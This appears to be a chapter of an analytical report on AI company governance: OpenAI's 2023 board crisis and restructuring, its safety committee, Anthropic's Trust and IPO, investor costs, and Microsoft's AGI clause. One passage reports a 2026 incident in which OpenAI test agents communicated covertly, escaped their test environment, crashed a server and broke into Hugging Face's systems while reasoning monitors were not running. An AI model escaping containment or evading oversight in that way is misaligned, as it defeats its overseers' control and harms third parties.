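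Sutskever had spent a year collecting evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, and the resulting document was 52 pages long. He and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things. Yet she signed the letter demanding his return. She may have distrusted him and still thought that removing him in this way would do more harm.

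Some of the testimony makes it harder to separate trust from safety. Murati said that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that the deployment of a GPT-4 model in India was one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that the model was not a great danger in itself, but that OpenAI needed reliable safety procedures in place before its models became more powerful.

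This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding. The directors don't appear to have dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous product. But part-time directors can't inspect a model, so they depend on managers to tell them whether the company followed its safety procedures, and they can't oversee safety if they can't believe the chief executive. The crisis therefore tested the board's power to dismiss a chief executive it distrusted. It is weaker evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a specific release, where it could show staff a failed safety test.

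Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. Two of the witnesses against him, Murati and Sutskever, had interests of their own because they now run other AI companies. The jury never had to decide whose account of 2023 to believe, because Musk had sued too late.

### When staff and suppliers outweigh the board

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's loss to drift caused by superstakeholders, the staff and suppliers with a claim on future profits. Hart and Zingales's theory of drift relies on small shareholders who might sell to a bidder with fewer scruples, but OpenAI had no such shareholders in 2023.

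The process begins when a young AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power but earns too little to pay for them entirely in cash. Banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in equity. OpenAI gave its employees stock or similar claims, and it gave Microsoft a share of future profits in return for an investment thought to have consisted largely of computing credits.

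Equity also changes what people want the company to do. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of doubling a company's value and a 10% chance of destroying it. An employee paid only a salary gains little if the plan works and loses their job if it fails. An employee with $5 million in stock gains $4 million on average. Similarly, a supplier that is only owed payment prefers a stable customer, while one that owns part of the customer may prefer a gamble.

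Ordinary shareholders might want the same gamble, but they can usually only vote or sell. Researchers can take their skills to a competitor, and a cloud provider can withhold computing power. Before the crisis, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. OpenAI's directors controlled neither the skills nor the computing power, much as Ben & Jerry's independent directors did not control the staff or money they needed to oppose Unilever.

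OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The company's valuation rose from $29 billion in 2023 to $80 billion in a share sale that closed in February 2024. That sale was already being planned when the board dismissed Altman. During the crisis, some investors considered valuing their OpenAI stakes at zero.

Microsoft's leverage may have affected OpenAI's mission well before that. According to the *New Yorker* investigation, Dario Amodei was working at OpenAI when Microsoft invested in 2019, and his main safety demand was the OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI. As the deal closed, he discovered that it gave Microsoft a veto over any merger under that promise. If that account is right, Microsoft could block one of OpenAI's best-known public commitments, even though the commitment stayed in the Charter.

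The chapter's account of November 2023 is, by its own description, partly speculative. Money probably wasn't the employees' only motive. Many of them liked Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to think he deserved dismissal. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either. If the board had finished an inquiry, prepared a permanent successor and explained its decision to employees, it might have kept enough of them to survive. These explanations partly support each other, because people who stand to lose millions of dollars will want a better reason for a dismissal than people who don't.

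Employees can also push for caution. Researchers who are hard to replace could threaten to leave over a reckless release, and owning stock would not necessarily deter them. Under the theory, this should be less common than pressure for profit, but it is still possible.

The chapter considers several ways to weaken the incentive. One is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents occur. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted from the mission would be a poor judge, so the chapter suggests an external referee resembling Anthropic's Trust. But these awards usually pay out after about three years. The harm from today's research might take much longer to appear, and few employees would accept waiting decades for their pay.

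A company could also borrow money on unusual terms and pay staff in cash. Some scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Others have proposed cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Either would cost money to the people pushing the company away from its mission. But it is hard to find enough lenders who care about the mission, especially for companies that now raise tens of billions of dollars at a time.

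### The plan to end nonprofit control

The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring tested mission controls differently, because the nonprofit's board itself proposed to give up its power. By then, almost all its members had joined after the crisis. On the day he was formally reinstated, Altman told Axios that the board's "highest priority" was to explore changes in governance, including whether a nonprofit should still control OpenAI. Thirteen months later, the company announced its plan to make the nonprofit a separate charity.

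OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money to build AGI from donations and investments with capped returns. Investors also had considerable leverage to press for a change. In spring 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion investment that could have shrunk by as much as half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's directors could also argue that a rich charity would serve the public better than one that controlled a company too poor to compete.

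Opponents replied that the charity's most valuable asset was its control of the company. They argued that selling control could pay for hospitals and schools, but that the money could not buy back the right to stop a dangerous model. Former OpenAI employees supported this view in a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which is some evidence that not everyone with a financial interest in a company favors profit.

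Musk also attacked the plan's price. In February 2025, he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman rejected the bid at once, but it made the conversion harder. Directors of a charity can't sell its assets cheaply to insiders, and now anyone could compare their price with a public offer. The offer may have been partly a tactic, since Musk had a competitor to promote, but the directors would still have found it awkward to explain why the nonprofit should accept less.

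The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the decisive power because they could sue to stop the conversion, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have delayed it past SoftBank's deadline. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and it credited discussions with both offices and with civic leaders.

The attorneys general succeeded where the 2023 directors had failed because they didn't need OpenAI's staff or Microsoft's computers to carry out a threat. An employee walkout would not have removed the legal obstacle. This limits the superstakeholder theory, because people who are essential to a company can overpower its board but have much less leverage over a state official with authority to sue.

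The result was still a compromise, because the nonprofit kept control of the board but no longer managed the business directly. Nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to make grants. Not For Private Gain describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public overall. Both judgments are reasonable, because Aprill compared the settlement with the plan it replaced, while Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's previous structure.

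### Two requests for delay, and one break-in

The best evidence that a mission guardian can affect a release comes from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, who testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for more data had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

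Kolter's testimony counts in the SSC's favor. The committee's public role can make it look like a formality, but apparently managers waited when it asked them to. He did not name the models, give the reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted. A three-month delay during a competitor's launch would be a much harder test of the committee's authority than a week's wait for missing test results. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the SSC, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Kolter testified under oath, but the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so a favorable account of the committee helped the company he oversees.

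In the July 2026 incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing and meant to keep isolated found ways to communicate, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No release was involved, but the SSC also oversees development. The table, which follows Not For Private Gain's account, shows when OpenAI faced decisions that the committee could have reviewed.

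| Date in 2026 | What happened | Safety decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand the significance | Whether to investigate further |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" | Whether to stop the evaluation |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations | Whether it was safe to resume |
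| July 16 to 21 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible | How to contain the agents and inform others |
| August 18 to 28 | OpenAI announced new safeguards and slower training, then restarted its largest training run | Whether the safeguards were sufficient |

It is still unclear whether the SSC took part in any of the decisions before the break-in, or whether anyone had told it about earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain argues that the company could have foreseen and avoided the incident. It points out that OpenAI's monitors, which check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations involved. One employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

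The missing information matters because the SSC could have failed in two different ways. If managers never told the committee about the earlier incidents, it couldn't use its veto on decisions it didn't know about. OpenAI could address that by requiring staff to report such incidents directly to the committee. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, better reporting would not have helped, and the fault would lie in its members' judgment or willingness to intervene.

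It is also possible that the members made a reasonable decision on the evidence they had. In June, the people closest to the evaluation did not think stopping was necessary, and a part-time committee might well have accepted their advice. But an independent committee exists partly to question advice from people who want to finish a project. OpenAI slowed its training only after the break-in became public. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC required that slowdown, supported it or only heard about it.

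### Anthropic's Trust in 2026

No public dispute has tested Anthropic's Trust the way one tested OpenAI's board in November 2023. The closest case came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The Trust reportedly had a part in limiting the release.

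The trustees could not have vetoed a wider release, but they could have replaced directors who supported one. If Anthropic's managers had planned a general release and changed their minds after hearing from the trustees, that power influenced the decision and the Trust passed a serious test. If the managers had already decided to hold the model back, the trustees only had to agree. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially by impressing large customers with the model's abilities and reducing the risk of an embarrassing misuse. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with additional safeguards, so the restriction delayed much of the revenue by about two months rather than eliminating it.

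Changes to Anthropic's safety policy are a harder test, because they can loosen a limit the company set for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that if one developer stopped alone, less careful competitors could end up in the lead. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board had to consult the Trust before approving changes, which let trustees object but didn't give them a vote.

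To judge the Trust's role in the new policy, outsiders would need to know what the trustees said about the change and whether the company altered its draft in response. The trustees' approval would not prove that they had given in to commercial pressure, because trustees who cared only about safety could have disagreed about the policy. If they objected and the board went ahead anyway, their objection would not show that the Trust was effective.

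The timing of the Trust's powers is also puzzling. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated from Anthropic's 2024 charter that the Trust would gain control of the board in 2025 at the latest, but the Trust did not have the right to elect a majority until February 2026. A later amendment may explain the difference. It would be useful to know whether the trustees agreed to wait and what they received in return, since trustees might make such a concession quietly.

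Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, an AI law scholar, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. A trustee who shares the founders' beliefs may defend them well against investors but find it much harder to oppose the founders.

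### How much a quiet record can show

These events are too few to estimate how often mission controls work, and they are not independent. The 2023 crisis brought in the board that later proposed to give up control, and the dispute over that proposal produced the agreement under which the SSC now operates. The rules have also changed since 2023, so the board's defeat is only a rough guide to what would happen if the Foundation tried to remove Altman today.

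For the same reason, Kolter's two successful requests are weak evidence. If managers complied with only half of the SSC's formal requests, and each decision was independent, two requests would both succeed a quarter of the time. Even if managers refused three out of four, both would succeed about 6% of the time. The informal delays he described add some support, but he didn't say how many there were, and small requests are easier to grant than large ones.

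The public is also more likely to hear about open conflicts than quiet influence. The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive was widely reported, but if a trustee persuades a manager to run another month of tests, the company may announce only a later release date. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a lack of public conflict whether a guardian is powerful. Managers may avoid proposing things they expect it to refuse, or the guardian may be powerless and never object.

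A company could help people tell them apart by recording what managers proposed before the guardian became involved and what they did afterward. It could publish the record after a delay if the details were sensitive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic routinely does this. The public learned of the SSC's two formal requests from testimony in a lawsuit brought by the owner of a competing AI company.

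## What the structures cost investors

When the SSC asks OpenAI to delay a model, OpenAI's investors wait longer for the revenue. Investors in a company with unusual governance also risk being unable to replace directors who decide badly, losing value in a fight over control, and having a court or regulator undo the structure they paid for. Investors still bought shares in Anthropic, which completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026.

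### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It sold another $26 billion of stock privately, mostly to its suppliers. Zinner calculated that the total came to nearly $120 billion, including the extra shares the underwriters bought.

Anthropic warned buyers about its governance on the first page of its registration statement, where it called its structure "novel" and described the directors' duty to the public, the Trust's board majority, the founders' votes and the company's controlled status. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk warnings in a filing of roughly 300. One warning concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

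Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still understated how much it would sacrifice for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, some investors paid too much. But he also read the filing as ruling out slowing AI development unless the whole industry did the same, which should reassure investors worried about profit.

The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, at about $97. They closed at $88.91 the next day and fell below $83 within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). Fortune reported that by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price.

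### Profit given up for the mission

Anthropic has already lost business because it refused on principle to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, Nolan reported. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and it warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

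A founder with ordinary supervoting shares could have refused too, so this loss isn't purely a cost of the Trust or of being a public benefit corporation. But public benefit status makes a refusal easier to defend if shareholders sue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly if a dispute like this one drew attention to it.

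Another cost is easier to calculate. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). If the company issues new shares for the fund, other shareholders' claim on its profits will shrink by about 5%, or $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing.

The cost of a halted release is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on who decides. Sharma explains that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto, which they don't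 have under the charter, though a company policy is probably easier to change than a charter right.

Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Published figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, an average of about $17 billion every 90 days. The company had $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to net about $117 billion from it. A 90-day delay therefore wouldn't threaten its survival, especially since customers would keep paying for existing models. Repeated delays would be more dangerous, because the company has also committed to $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

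The effect on the share price would depend on what customers did. If the delay only moved all of Anthropic's future profits back by 90 days, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year, the company would lose a little over 2% of its value. But its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, and a rival with a better model could permanently win many of those new customers, which could make the loss several times larger.

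An investor can limit the loss from Anthropic losing customers by also owning its rivals, which would gain most of those customers. Axios expected most institutional investors to end up owning several large AI companies anyway.

### Directors whom shareholders can't replace

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders on three of its seven directors and have no vote on the other four. They also have little power to make the trustees do their job. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement in October, making at least some of its terms public. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep at least that much until the lawsuit ends.

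The calculation leaves out the founders' special share. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general votes either, so at a valuation of $1.5 trillion the voting stock was worth at most about $1.1 trillion. Shareholders need 10% of that stock to enforce the trust agreement, which could cost around $100 billion. A shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue over how the directors balance their three interests. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% test, so public shareholders who can't meet it have to rely on parties they might want to challenge.

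Pension officials and the Council of Institutional Investors criticized SpaceX, but two of their complaints also apply to Anthropic. Its founders' special voting rights have no fixed expiry date, and it uses its controlled status to skip a rule on board independence. ISS and Glass Lewis, the largest proxy advisers, recommend how institutions should vote. Both have generally opposed directors at newly listed companies whose unequal voting rights don't expire within about seven years. A campaign on those grounds could embarrass Anthropic's directors, but it couldn't remove them while the founders voted together.

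Shareholders generally dislike public benefit corporations because the form gives the board more power, ABC News noted. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, refusing him would have breached their duties because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer, which would deprive shareholders of the high price. At Anthropic this probably costs shareholders little, because few bidders could afford the company and the founders and the Trust could frustrate almost any bid.

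Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets data company, scored Anthropic's governance 8.0. It thought the details could lower the score to 5.5 or raise it to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Its analysts didn't know whether the founders would get control or whether the Trust would keep its status. The founders did get control of the general vote, and the Trust kept its board majority.

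A large investor can ask for better terms before buying. Afterward, the only dependable remedy is to sell, which a fund that has to match a market index can't easily do. Long-term holders should probably demand a bigger discount than short-term ones, because studies of companies with unequal voting rights suggest that the damage appears as the companies age.

### A fight over control

In November 2023, some investors considered writing off their OpenAI stakes. Three months later, a share sale valued the company at $80 billion. A fight over control may cost investors almost nothing or almost everything, so the risk is hard to price. They have to estimate both how likely a fight is and how likely it is to end with the staff leaving.

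Anthropic's founders run the company while the Trust elects most of its directors, so the board and the managers could end up on opposite sides of a serious disagreement. Even without a crisis, managers may need agreement from the trustees or the directors the trustees elect. Fried told Gioino that this "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

Clear rules for pausing a release could keep a dispute over one model from becoming a fight over who runs the company. Sharma wants companies to specify who can pause a release, what evidence justifies a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can override the decision. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Such rules would have done little for OpenAI in 2023, when the directors distrusted the chief executive himself.

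Investors can also buy put options, which give them the right to sell shares at a fixed price. The options would protect them in a sudden crisis like OpenAI's but are less useful against a slow decline, because most expire within a year or two and replacing them is expensive.

### Why strong demand doesn't show that governance was free

Investors bought Anthropic shares at $83, but nobody knows what they would have paid if the company had an ordinary board. If they would have paid $90, the structure cost $7 a share even though the sale succeeded. Existing owners, including the founders and employees, would have borne most of that cost, because Anthropic would have had to sell more of the company to raise the same money. New investors lose only if the risks turn out to be worse than the price allowed for.

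Comparing Anthropic's market value with its earlier valuation doesn't show what its governance structure costs investors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that a private funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. At the end of the stock's first day of trading, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 80% more. In between, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes for the first time, to protect them from shareholder pressure. But the business was growing so fast that the increase can't reasonably be credited to those votes.

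Blaming governance for Anthropic's disappointing price would be just as wrong. In early September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion after its first day of trading. It fell short, but its growth had slowed over the summer, and OpenAI's newest model had impressed many customers.

Alphabet allows a cleaner comparison because the public can buy otherwise identical shares with one vote or none. In recent years the two have usually traded at nearly the same price. This shows that a vote is worth little when the founders can outvote everyone else, but it doesn't measure how founder control affects Alphabet's value, because nobody can observe what the company would be worth without it.

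Demand for Anthropic's stock also came partly from investors who had little choice. Anyone who wanted a share of its profits had to accept its governance, and index funds buy whatever enters their index. Even if governance lowered the price by a few percent, the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price changes. A 3% discount on an $83 share is about $2.50, while the price fell by more than $8 between the first day's close and the second's.

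### A worked discount

An investor can estimate a discount by listing the events that might reduce the company's value, then multiplying the probability of each by the loss it would cause. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the directors will put the mission first in a decision that destroys 30% of the company's value. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3% of that value.

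The same structure might also prevent losses by stopping a reckless release that would have led to a ruinous lawsuit or a catastrophe.

| Effect of the structure | Change in probability | Value lost if it happens | Effect on expected value | Effect on an $83 share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costly decision for the mission | Up 10 percentage points | 30% | −3.0% | −$2.49 |
| Ruinous lawsuit | Down 5 percentage points | 20% | +1.0% | +$0.83 |
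| Catastrophe | Down 4 percentage points | 90% | +3.6% | +$2.99 |
| Total | | | +1.6% | +$1.33 |

If the structure prevents only lawsuits, the investor should still take 2% off the price. If it also prevents catastrophes, the shares are worth 1.6% more than they would be under ordinary governance. (Adding the rows is an approximation that works when the events rarely happen together.)

The result depends a lot on the last row. If a catastrophe would wipe out the whole company, the structure breaks even by making a catastrophe two percentage points less likely. Total loss is a realistic assumption, since Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. But nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so careful investors could disagree about whether the structure makes the company worth less or more.

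A pension fund has more to gain than the table suggests, because an AI disaster could also hurt the other companies it owns. Suppose 2% of the fund's money is in Anthropic, so the 3% discount costs it 0.06% of its assets. Suppose also that a disaster would take 10% off the rest of its investments, and that the structure makes one less likely by one percentage point. That reduction in risk is worth about 0.1% of the fund's assets, so the fund gains overall, even if someone who owned only Anthropic would not. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) makes the related point that people can bear the financial risks of an AI downturn without owning AI stocks.

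### OpenAI's conditional funding

OpenAI's investors made governance a condition of their funding, which Anthropic's public shareholders couldn't do. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in the spring and $30 billion at the end of the year. The second payment could have been cut to $10 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by then.

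The restructuring tied to that $20 billion was supposed to end nonprofit control and replace capped returns with ordinary shares. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but went ahead with the new shares. SoftBank still completed its investment that December. This suggests investors cared more about the caps on their profit than about who appointed the board.

Conditions like these limit the risk that a court or regulator will undo a structure, because the investor can hold back money until the authorities have agreed to it. But only investors large enough to negotiate can get them, and they don't protect anyone from a lawsuit that succeeds later.

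Musk's lawsuit posed that danger. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, but his claims survived until the 2026 trial. Musk's expert traced $134 billion to his donations, about 16% of OpenAI's $840 billion valuation. An investor who saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would have to pay the full sum should have taken 1.6% off the price. An order reversing the restructuring might have cost shareholders more if it had brought back the caps.

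The verdict greatly reduced this risk, but Musk planned to appeal, and the attorneys general can still enforce their conditions on the restructuring. Anthropic faces less of this risk because it was never a charity, so no donor can accuse it of taking a charity's assets.

### What a listing could change at OpenAI

On June 8, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement but hadn't decided when to list, according to AllMind. A listing would leave the Foundation in control but give OpenAI a new reason to ask for looser terms. Fried told Gioino that if the structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

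Anthropic's listing makes such a request harder to justify. OpenAI can't easily claim that the public won't buy shares in a company with a mission guardian when Anthropic has just sold a record amount of them. OpenAI could reply that its own structure is less favorable to investors, since the Foundation appoints every director and the board must ignore profit when deciding on safety and security. That might justify a lower share price, but it is a weak reason to change the structure, because the attorneys general agreed to those terms to protect the public.

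Anyone who buys OpenAI's shares will have to consider that the constraints on the company could loosen or tighten. Weaker nonprofit control would probably raise the share price at first, since it would make a costly halt less likely. But the court hearing California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could order stricter safeguards. Investors also can't yet tell how often OpenAI's directors will have to ignore profit, because the scope of that duty isn't public.

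### Whether mission controls keep staff and trust

Supporters argue that mission controls protect a company's value even when no disaster threatens. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer a company whose managers must answer to a guardian, and customers may trust it with more sensitive work. With the invented figures above, if a staff exodus would destroy 20% of the company's value, the structure would make up for the 3% discount by making an exodus 15 percentage points less likely. That is a large effect, but believable for companies that depend so heavily on scarce researchers.

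OpenAI's history is mostly evidence against this view. Nearly all of its employees threatened to leave over something its guardians did. Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, link the combination of a nonprofit and a business to friction on the board and the later loss of safety researchers. However, those researchers left after the guardians were defeated, so their departure may instead show that some staff leave when mission controls fail.

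Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later founded their own AI companies, and Gioino reported that neither company adopted a mission guardian. Both founders needed to recruit researchers who care about safety and apparently thought they could do so without one. After 2023, they also had personal reasons to avoid a board that could dismiss them.

Anthropic has grown quickly with the Trust in place, and investors valued it highly even after it lost government business over the limits on military use. But its stated mission may attract people more than its legal structure does. Google DeepMind also says it wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" (Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*), and it has nothing comparable to the Trust to guard that mission. Researchers also care about pay, colleagues and the quality of the models.

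If a dispute over the Trust's designated board seat ever comes to a vote of Anthropic's employees, the result may show how much the Trust itself matters to them.

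## What the structures mean for partners and customers

An investor who dislikes an AI company's governance can demand a lower price, sell the shares or buy stock in a rival as well. A business that has built its products on the company's models has fewer ways to protect itself. If a model disappears or its terms change, the business has to rewrite software, test it again and explain the delay to its own customers. The business can't vote on the AI company's directors, isn't entitled to a prospectus, and may learn of a change only after the company has made it.

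### Microsoft as a partner without a vote

In November 2023, Microsoft had more at stake in OpenAI than any other company. *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023) put its stake at 49%. But the stake was a claim on capped profits and gave Microsoft no vote on the directors, who dismissed Sam Altman with almost no warning to the company. Microsoft later received an observer seat on the board, but held it only until July 2024. An observer can learn that directors are losing confidence in a chief executive, which would have been useful in 2023, but can't vote on the dismissal.

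Microsoft now also depends on OpenAI as a customer. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at year-end, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*. That debt equals about three months of Microsoft's average sales to OpenAI that year. In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

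After the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If it bought none of the shares OpenAI sold in February 2026, it now owns about 23.5%. A long halt to OpenAI's releases could hurt Microsoft as an owner, a creditor, a seller of computing power and a user of the models, but Microsoft doesn't choose any of the people who could order such a halt.

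### The clause about artificial general intelligence

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The OpenAI Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can disagree about almost every part of that definition. Fortune (2025) reported that, until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI.

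The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology under a charity's control instead of a large company's. For Microsoft, it also meant that a nonprofit board it hadn't elected could remove the basis of a whole line of products without winning a shareholder vote or showing that Microsoft had broken the contract.

The OpenAI board's power to declare AGI could have affected Microsoft's plans even if the board never used it. Suppose a product built on OpenAI's models would earn Microsoft $2 billion a year for five years, or $10 billion in total. If there is a 20% chance before each year that the board declares AGI and ends the product, the expected earnings fall to about $5.4 billion. Microsoft might then spend less on the product, or offer OpenAI something in return for better terms.

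A 2023 agreement reportedly made the test more concrete. As Willison recounts, The Information reported that the agreement treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Microsoft was one of those investors, so it would have lost its rights only when OpenAI seemed able to pay it in full. This protected Microsoft much better than the Charter's definition did, but somebody still had to predict what a system could earn. Microsoft reportedly continued to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

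OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, which gave Microsoft a chance to renegotiate, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The table is based on Microsoft's announcements (2025, 2026).

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | The announced terms no longer mention AGI |
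| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Whether those rights are exclusive | Yes, until AGI | Yes, until AGI | No |

The October agreement kept some of the consequences of reaching AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would lose its rights to confidential research methods at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. On February 27, 2026, the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

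Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. In exchange for more certainty, Microsoft gave up its exclusive license, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI.

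Microsoft and the businesses that buy OpenAI's models from it can now plan further ahead, partly because the nonprofit lost a safeguard for its mission that could keep AGI out of a commercial partner's hands. Microsoft still can't count on every future model, because its license doesn't oblige OpenAI to finish any given model, and the published terms don't settle whether Microsoft could sell one that the SSC had held back.

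### What customers did in November 2023

On the Monday after Altman's dismissal, The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Others approached Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller AI developer, and Amazon's cloud business set up a team to answer their questions. Charlie Dolan, the founder of DSQ Solutions, was considering a switch. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "We chose OpenAI because of its perceived stability."

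Many customers also considered Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which ran its own copies of OpenAI's models. Switching to Azure would have helped if OpenAI could no longer run its service, but it would have helped less if the researchers had left and there were no new models to copy.

Nine days after the Monday report, Altman told staff that OpenAI "did not lose a single customer", in a message that he and Taylor published on the company's website. Both accounts could be true. Customers could have called Anthropic without leaving OpenAI, and few large companies could have replaced a supplier in less than two weeks. But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed Altman's statement, and he had an obvious reason to reassure customers.

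Customers' slower response is probably more informative. Dotan (2024), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify*, found that companies were keeping OpenAI but moving some future work elsewhere. Senior leaders at Walmart reminded technical staff to build on the retailer's own platform, which can switch between developers' models, instead of going directly to OpenAI. Walmart said it had always wanted its tools to work with many models.

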